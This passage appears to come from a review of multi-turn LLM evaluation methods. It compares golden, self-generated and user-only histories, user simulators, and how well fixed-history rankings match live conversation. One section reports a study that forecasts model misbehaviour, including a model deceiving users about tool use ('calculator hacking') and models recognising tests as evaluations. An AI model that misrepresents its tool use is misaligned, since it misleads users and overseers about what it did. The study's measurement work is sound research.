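*The Cost of Conversation* provides evidence of such harm. Its questions about videos also gave the clues one at a time. Deleting the models' earlier replies helped all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but replacing them with "Noted." helped only four. Kimi-VL-A3B scored 20.8 with its own replies, 27.1 with none and 7.9 with "Noted.", so the placeholder lowered its score far more than its own replies did. DeepSeek's loss of 14.9 points might have a similar cause. Deleting its replies instead of replacing them would help test this.

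Even deleting the model's earlier replies recovers only part of the loss. GPT-4.1 gained 5.6 points on the video questions, about half of what it had lost by receiving the clues one at a time. Information spread over several messages seems hard to use, whatever the assistant said in between. Laban and colleagues saw this in a task where the user supplied new documents at each turn and the model updated a summary. At the eighth turn, 20% of the summary's citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third messages.

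*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance over multi-turn conversations to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it. Using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions considerably reduced the drop. This result shows that clearer input helps, but it doesn't rule out harm from the model's earlier replies, since a clear instruction could also override a bad reply.

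In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, hold ordinary conversations, then trained it towards what it would probably have written without seeing its earlier replies. Its accuracy on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, with little change on tasks given whole. However, the training also pushed its final answers towards those it would give with the whole task restated, so not all of the gain comes from removing its earlier replies.

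### One reply at a time

Replacing the whole history can't show which reply caused the harm, so *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* includes a second experiment, Turn Surgery. It replaces a single reply with "Acknowledged." and then has the model regenerate all its later replies to the recorded user messages.

The researchers chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task in one message. They edited each earlier reply in turn, which gave 1,440 usable reruns. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, but averaged over conversations, 57.6% of edits changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether editing it helped.

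The 63.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If each rerun had a one-in-ten chance of improving by luck alone, 47% of conversations would improve at least once in six reruns. Many of these conversations had also already failed outright, so luck could make them better but not worse.

Chance clearly affected some of the results. For 60 of the conversations, the researchers repeated the edit with the largest effect two more times, with the models' randomness setting at zero. All three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, harmed or changed nothing in only 43 conversations (71.7%).

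The fairest comparison is between an edited rerun and an unedited one, in which the model keeps the original reply but still rewrites everything after it. The researchers ran this comparison on 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. Of 219 edits, 57 gave a better result than the unedited rerun, 35 gave a worse one and 127 made no difference. The average gain was 8.5 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 15.4. The 237 conversations had gained 14.8 points over their original results. The samples differ, so the gap between the two gains doesn't measure luck exactly, but the controlled result is more reliable. It shows that single replies cause some later failures, at least in this model.

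On the same 40 conversations, replacing every earlier reply raised the score by 35.8 points compared with an unedited rerun of the last reply. The gain across all 2,973 conversations was much smaller, at 2.7 points, because the 40 had gone badly and their scores had little room to fall. Replacing every earlier reply also helped far more than replacing just one, perhaps partly because a wrong assumption often appears in several replies, so removing one reply leaves the assumption in the others. In the larger experiment, 100 of the 151 conversations that improved at least once had more than one reply whose replacement helped.

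### Real conversations

Real users don't usually split a task into neat pieces. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* uses 350 recorded conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten turns long. Four models answered the users' messages, once with the full history and once with each earlier assistant reply replaced by "[Response provided]". GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the recordings, so other models had written most or all of them. Leaving them out lowered quality modestly overall, and only one of the four models did about as well without them. In a further experiment, the history held the tested model's own replies, and the results were split. GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better without their replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did worse. (DeepSeek's advantage disappeared when the judge read only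 the final answers and not the reasoning.)

The researchers also tried replacing each reply in the recordings with a one-sentence summary. For three of the four models, quality was about as good as with the full text or better. The gist of what the assistant had said often seemed to be enough, without the exact words. With the full text, the models sometimes answered an earlier question again. For example, one user asked why a training method divides by a certain quantity, then whether this would slow learning after a change in the data. With the full history, most of the model's second answer was about the first question.

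After the first turn, 36.4% of user messages were self-contained requests, such as asking how to call one Python function inside another. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without saying what to change. Answers to the self-contained requests were about equally good with and without the assistant's earlier replies. The full history helped most with follow-up messages. The sample covers mainly English conversations on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing, so the shares may differ in other conversations.

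### Three errors that carried over

The same work gives examples of errors that can occur when the model's earlier replies stay in the context. A user asked Qwen3-4B for a research paper on novels with child narrators, and it included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. When the user then asked for an abstract and supplied new text that mentioned neither book, the model listed both again.

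Two other examples come from maths problems revealed over several turns. In one, John cuts up an 80-foot tree, uses 80% of it for 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells them for $1.20 each, so he earns $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height of the tree, it made up a diameter of 10 inches and calculated a volume. It carried that volume through the next four turns and arrived at $97.80. Without its earlier replies in its context, it answered $96.

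In the remaining example, GPT-5.2 had to work out how much tea a party started with, given that 10 quarts were left over. The user first said that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, and the model correctly answered 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. The user then added that 16 students drank 2 quarts each, which brought the total to 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. The model answered 10.5 gallons because it treated the new group as a replacement for the first. Without its earlier replies in the history, it answered 12. The harmful reply was correct given the information available at the time, so a careful annotator might have approved it for a golden history, and the same confusion could have followed.

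To estimate how common such problems are, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for harm caused by earlier replies, and it flagged 14.3% of them. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than the length of the history. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat an error from a reply that has been removed. The models' partial recovery on maths problems is stronger evidence, because those problems have known answers.

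### Two effects in one score

A golden-context test goes further than these edits, because it also puts correct replies in the history. Write *S*<sub>user</sub> for a model's score on user-only histories. With the same user messages throughout, the gap between its golden score and its score on its own history has two parts:

$$S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{self}} = (S_{\text{user}} - S_{\text{self}}) + (S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{user}})$$

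The first bracket is the effect of removing the model's replies, and the second is the effect of adding good ones. Ye and colleagues' user-only condition allows the same split. The first bracket is a net effect, because removing the replies helps some conversations and hurts others. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, removing them turned 15.7% of all conversations scored as right or wrong from failure to success and 10.1% from success to failure, a net gain of 5.6 points.

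Suppose a golden history would have raised the success rate on those conversations from the original 69% to 80%. Of that 11-point gain, 5.6 points would come from removing the models' own replies, good and bad together, and the rest from adding correct ones. A tester might report that the models' own errors had lowered the success rate by 11 points, but the harmful replies alone could have lowered it by much more or much less, depending on how many of the changed results were luck.

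The second part of the gap also varies greatly between models. *The Cost of Conversation* includes a condition in which an earlier reply contains the correct final answer. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 44.6 to 92.7, but GPT-4.1's only from 48.2 to 59.1. Few golden histories reveal the answer so fully, but a model that readily copies from its history will still gain more from a golden one, even if its own replies had not lowered its score.

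Nobody has found a simple rule for predicting which of its own earlier replies a model is better off without. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a program trained to predict when the full history would produce a better answer, using the text of the conversation, its length and the type of request. Its predictions were only moderately accurate. A tester who wants to know whether the earlier replies help or hurt therefore has to rerun the conversations with the replies removed, and should also rerun them unedited to show how many results change by chance.

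### When the user can't react

A replay can show how a reply affects what the model writes later, but not how it affects what the user says next. TurnFlow's results with replayed user messages suggest that the effect on the user can matter a great deal.

The omission is probably less serious for tasks given in pieces, because the simulated user reveals the same facts whatever the model says, and only their order and wording depend on its replies. Real users are freer to change what they say in response to the model. In one of the recorded conversations, a user asked GPT-4 to fix a program that was supposed to keep a population of 10 individuals but sometimes ended with 5 or 7. After the first attempted fix it ended with 2, after the next with 8, and after another with 2 again. The user then gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

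If a tester replaced the first failed repair with "Acknowledged.", the recorded user would still complain about a population of 2, which came from code that is no longer in the conversation. If the tester substituted a correct repair, the user would still report a fault the assistant had already fixed.

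## Do fixed-history scores predict live conversation?

Testers mostly use fixed histories to compare models, and a ranking could be correct even if every score is too high. To check, a tester can have people talk to the same models and see whether the ranking changes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Ditch the Gold Standard* with four systems that answer questions about a passage. BERT, the simplest, reads the last two questions and answers along with the new question. GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD have extra components for linking a question to earlier turns.

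The usual test for these systems was QuAC, a set of conversations in which one person asks about a passage that only the other can see. Like CoQA, it is a golden-context test with human answers in the history. For the live version, crowdworkers who couldn't see the passage asked a system 8 to 12 questions about it, for a total of 1,446 conversations on 100 passages. Each worker then read the passage and marked the answers. Two more people checked the marks because workers had tended to accept any answer of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question.

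| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers in the history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| The system's own answers in the history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own answers, with some questions rewritten (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversation (answers judged correct) | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

Only the models' rankings can be compared between the last row and the others, because people accept any correct answer, while F1 rewards matching words. GraphFlow beat BERT on golden context but came last in live conversation, where ExCorD's lead over HAM also disappeared.

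The live gap between BERT and GraphFlow is small. With about 3,700 questions each, it is 1.8 standard errors even if every question counts as independent, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The second row is better evidence that GraphFlow handles its own history badly. GraphFlow's score fell by 15.3 points when its own answers replaced the human ones, compared with 8.6 for BERT, so the two systems swapped ranks, much as models A and B did in the earlier calculation.

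### What people chose to ask

The live ranking also reflects differences in the questions people asked each model. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the correct response was to say so. These made up 34.6% of the questions people asked BERT but 20.6% of those they asked GraphFlow. Li and colleagues point out that GraphFlow seldom declines to answer, and that even a wrong answer gives a person something to ask about next.

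BERT was right on 95.2% of its unanswerable questions and 75.9% of its answerable ones. For GraphFlow the figures were 72.5% and 83.2%. If both had faced QuAC's own mix, in which 20.2% of questions are unanswerable, their overall accuracy would have been

$$\text{BERT: } 0.798 \times 75.9 + 0.202 \times 95.2 \approx 79.8$$

$$\text{GraphFlow: } 0.798 \times 83.2 + 0.202 \times 72.5 \approx 81.0$$

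With that mix, GraphFlow leads again, as it did on golden context. BERT's lead in live conversation therefore depends on people having asked it more questions that it could correctly decline. A fixed history can't reproduce this effect, but it isn't clear that the effect should count in BERT's favour, because a person who is repeatedly told there is no answer may run out of good questions.

### Rewriting the questions that no longer fit

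Replaying QuAC's questions with each system's own answers in the history ranked the systems consistently with live conversation. But when Li and colleagues examined 100 of ExCorD's replayed conversations, they found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. Of these invalid questions, 44.0% contained a word such as "it" that no longer referred to anything, 39.1% didn't follow from the conversation, and 16.9% now had a different correct answer.

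One conversation begins by asking for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb. The human answer is "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" ExCorD responded that it couldn't answer the first question, so "it" in the next question had no song to refer to. In 37.0% of the cases where "it" or a similar word had nothing to refer to, the system had answered an open question correctly, but its answer differed from the recorded one.

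To repair such questions, Li and colleagues used a program that identifies what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. They ran it twice on each question, once with the human answers before it and once with the system's. If the results differ, the program replaces the phrase with the name from the human version. In a manual check, 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid, and it flagged 72% of all the invalid questions.

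Rewriting the questions barely changed the systems' scores and did not change their ranking. It helped more when results were compared passage by passage, to see whether a test and the live conversations favoured the same system. On this measure, golden context agreed with the human verdicts least often. Rewriting agreed most often for four of the six pairs of systems, and the unrewritten questions did better than the rewritten ones for the other two. No automatic method reached 70% agreement. Even a perfect test would have fallen short of 100%, because each system had only about three live conversations per passage, which made the human verdicts noisy.

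### Eight models remember a life

*AMemGym* makes a similar comparison with chat models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. A simulated user talks about a life that changes over 11 periods, and after each period the model answers ten multiple-choice questions that depend on the user's current circumstances. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it did as well as when it received the facts directly. In the fixed version, every model reads conversations that GPT-4.1 had with the simulated user. These histories are not golden, because nobody corrected GPT-4.1's replies.

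| Model | Own conversations | GPT-4.1's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.327 | 0.317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.269 | 0.204 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.152 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.149 | 0.164 |

The eight models form 27 pairs, excluding one tie, and 25 keep their order. Both exceptions involve Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which drops from third place to fifth. GPT-4.1 rises from fifth to third, but its score does not change because the fixed histories are its own conversations.

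The order changed more when *AMemGym* compared ten memory set-ups, all using GPT-4.1-mini. Most set-ups save notes from the conversation and retrieve some of them later. Nine of the 45 pairs changed order. In the assistant's own conversations, retrieving 30 notes scored 0.291, ahead of 0.275 for ten notes and 0.251 for 50. On the fixed histories, taken from GPT-4.1's conversations, ten notes scored highest, at 0.273, and 30 notes scored 0.253. A developer who tuned the system on the fixed histories would choose ten notes and score about 5% lower in live conversation than with 30.

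Two models or memory set-ups swapped rank only when their live scores were within 0.035 of each other. The test has only 20 simulated users, so chance may explain some of these swaps. The design also limits how far the two versions can differ, because each session opens with a prepared user message that reveals the relevant facts regardless of what the assistant said earlier.

### Interpreters on a script

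*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) found even smaller differences. It tested models as interpreters between two speakers with no common language. In the scripted version, both speakers' lines came from a prepared six-turn conversation, as with replayed user turns. In the live version, language models played the speakers and responded to the translations they received. An LLM judge checked each translation against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was suitably polite.

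Haznitrama and Oh ran two models live, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, on six language pairs. Scripted and live scores were generally close. The difference was significant in four of the 12 comparisons, and the live score was higher each time. They conclude that a script captures most of what a live simulation measures, at a fraction of the cost.

Fixed-history scores could plausibly predict live performance in translation, where each new sentence can largely be translated on its own. When Flash-Lite could see the earlier turns, its score rose by at most 2.4 points on any language pair. But both models scored above 85%, and the much weaker interpreters in the study took only the scripted test, so the result doesn't show whether a ranking from that test would hold in live conversation.

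Haznitrama and Oh also warn that the checklist of criteria can affect the scores. Some live conversations followed an outline of what each speaker meant to convey, which also fixed the criteria in advance. Others had no outline, and their criteria were written afterwards. The conversations without an outline scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons, and Haznitrama and Oh attribute part of that gap to the checklists. The live scores combine both kinds, so the checklists may also have contributed to the live conversations' advantage over the script.

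In a small follow-up, Haznitrama and Oh found that most of the apparent benefit of conversation had come from easier criteria. The two models had scored about 16 points higher in the multi-turn test than on single sentences. For each model, Haznitrama and Oh took five conversations whose opening sentence was also in the single-sentence test. The opening turns scored 22 to 24 points above their single-sentence results when graded with a multi-turn checklist, but came within a few points of those results when graded with the original single-sentence checklist.

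### The simulated user's own errors

*AMemGym* and the translation study both used simulated users, so a gap between their fixed and live scores could come from flaws in the simulator rather than from fixing the history. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured such flaws in customer service. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks that normally use a simulated customer, and their behavior was compared with that of 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

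Simulated customers were mostly easier to help. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Very short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote, but GPT-4o almost never wrote them. Simulators also put more details into each message. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who offers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. In TurnFlow, using fixed templates instead of a simulated user to state the required facts raised the pass rate by seven points, to 43.5%.

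The choice of simulator matters too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AMemGym*, by contrast, reports that the choice of simulator had little effect on its results, perhaps because its prepared messages already contain the key facts.

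Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 of the tasks to cover every level of difficulty and gave them to people in four countries. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Chance explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row and still be able to do it. The simulated results were also closer to those for speakers of Standard American English, with whom the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, than to those for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it succeeded on 39.4%.

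A simulator that made every model look better by the same amount could still rank them correctly. *SimulatorArena* offers some evidence that simulators can rank models correctly. It collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine models on a maths problem or a document, then repeated the tasks with simulated users. With a basic simulator, the ratings' rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of the real user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The correlations were calculated across combinations of a model with a difficulty level or type of document, so they could partly reflect the simulator's ability to recognise which tasks are hard.

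Human ratings also vary. In *SimulatorArena*, two people who worked on the same document topic with the same model rated their interactions differently 78.5% of the time. In 35.3% of pairs working on the same maths problem, only one person reached the right answer. A single live conversation, even with a real user, is therefore a poor standard for judging a fixed-history score.

A simulated user who favours one model would do the most damage to a ranking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, created such users, who excused a chosen agent's errors and accepted its imperfect work. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing methods for checking simulators detected it. The paper's own method did, although it was little better than chance when only a tenth of the conversations were biased. The paper also compared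 six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one from *SimulatorArena* best reproduced the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions, but another behaved more like those users.

### Real conversations with a new last reply

A tester can use real users' messages without holding new conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message and have an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. A grading model counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI can repeat the count after release to check how well the first count predicted the model's behaviour.

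These histories are realistic because people wrote the messages for their own purposes, and the random sample doesn't favour difficult cases. They also don't look like tests. When GPT-5.2 was shown complete conversations, it classified 5.1% of the regenerated ones and 5.4% of those from real use as evaluations. For ordinary benchmarks and safety tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The histories are not golden, because the previous model wrote the assistant's replies and nobody corrected them. Correcting them would make the forecast less realistic, since users often respond to a model's mistakes, and the next model's users will do the same. If π is the new model and π′ the old one, the forecast is

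$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\pi'}}\,[\,s(\pi(h), h)\,]$$

This is *S*<sub>self</sub>(π) with the old model's conversations in place of the new model's. It includes late turns, but with the old model's accumulated mistakes rather than the new model's.

Williams and colleagues examined releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave did so in seven. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

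The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviours are far more common than others, so a forecast of no change might also correlate well. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results. For that model, regenerating replies came closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed, it came closer for eight.

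The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test software and the real product. If the software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's histories would have been a factor of about 2.5.

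That is the most direct measurement here of how much borrowed histories reduce accuracy. The result is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related and have similar users. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and tests on the WildChat histories correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The users, their requests and the source model had all changed since those conversations, so the result doesn't show how much the older replies mattered.

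The method regenerates one reply and stops, so it doesn't show how a user would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their early estimates. But their result covers rates of misbehaviour, and a model's accuracy over a long task may depend much more on its own earlier replies.

### Large gaps, near ties and the missing test

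In the comparisons by Li and colleagues and *AMemGym*, models or systems with very different live scores kept their order on fixed histories, and only those with close live scores switched places. A large gap can also stay about the same size. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4o-mini by 0.187 in live conversation and by 0.175 on fixed histories from GPT-4.1's conversations. Fixed histories therefore seem good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between models with similar scores or to tune the settings of a memory system.

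Live results may be harder to predict for longer tasks. *UserSWE* (2026) had coding agents work with a simulated user for up to eight turns. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6-Astra had solved the fewest tasks through the third turn and the most by the eighth. That test had no fixed histories, but it shows that a ranking can depend on how many turns the test runs. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which tests software that chooses a model for each message, now has one track with recorded conversations and another with a simulated user. A tester could check whether two such tracks produce the same ranking.

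None of these studies scores current chat models on human-curated histories and then has people talk to the same models about the same tasks. Cost is one obstacle, though not a prohibitive one. For two models that each succeed about half the time, detecting a ten-point difference in live conversation with 80% probability takes about 390 conversations per model, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,570. At the $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation paid in *SimulatorArena*, the larger test would cost roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per model.
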